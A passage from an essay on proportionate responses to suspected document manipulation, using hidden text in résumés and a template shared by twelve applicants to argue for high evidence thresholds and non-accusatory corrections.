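The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, that makes *H* ten times *B* and puts the threshold at 91%. The insurer would need evidence beyond the hidden text, such as a forged letter or a customer's admission, before it accused any of the twelve.

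The harm can last well beyond the decision. A customer on a shared fraud register may struggle to buy insurance elsewhere, and a small supplier barred from public contracts may have to close. Innocent people often can't clear themselves, because they don't have the evidence. Nora, for example, could hardly have proved that she never noticed a line of invisible text.

Innocent people may also look like members of a conspiracy. The twelve résumés made from Nora's template contain the same hidden line. An investigator who hadn't found the template could assume a paid service had added the line and treat the repetition as proof against all twelve applicants.

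An organisation can correct a wrong decision without accusing anyone. An insurer can often ask for its money back because the policy didn't cover the loss, and an employer can withdraw an interview invitation because the candidate lacks a required skill. Before an organisation imposes a penalty, it should show the person the suspicious passage and ask for an explanation. Nora might have been able to name the template in her first reply.
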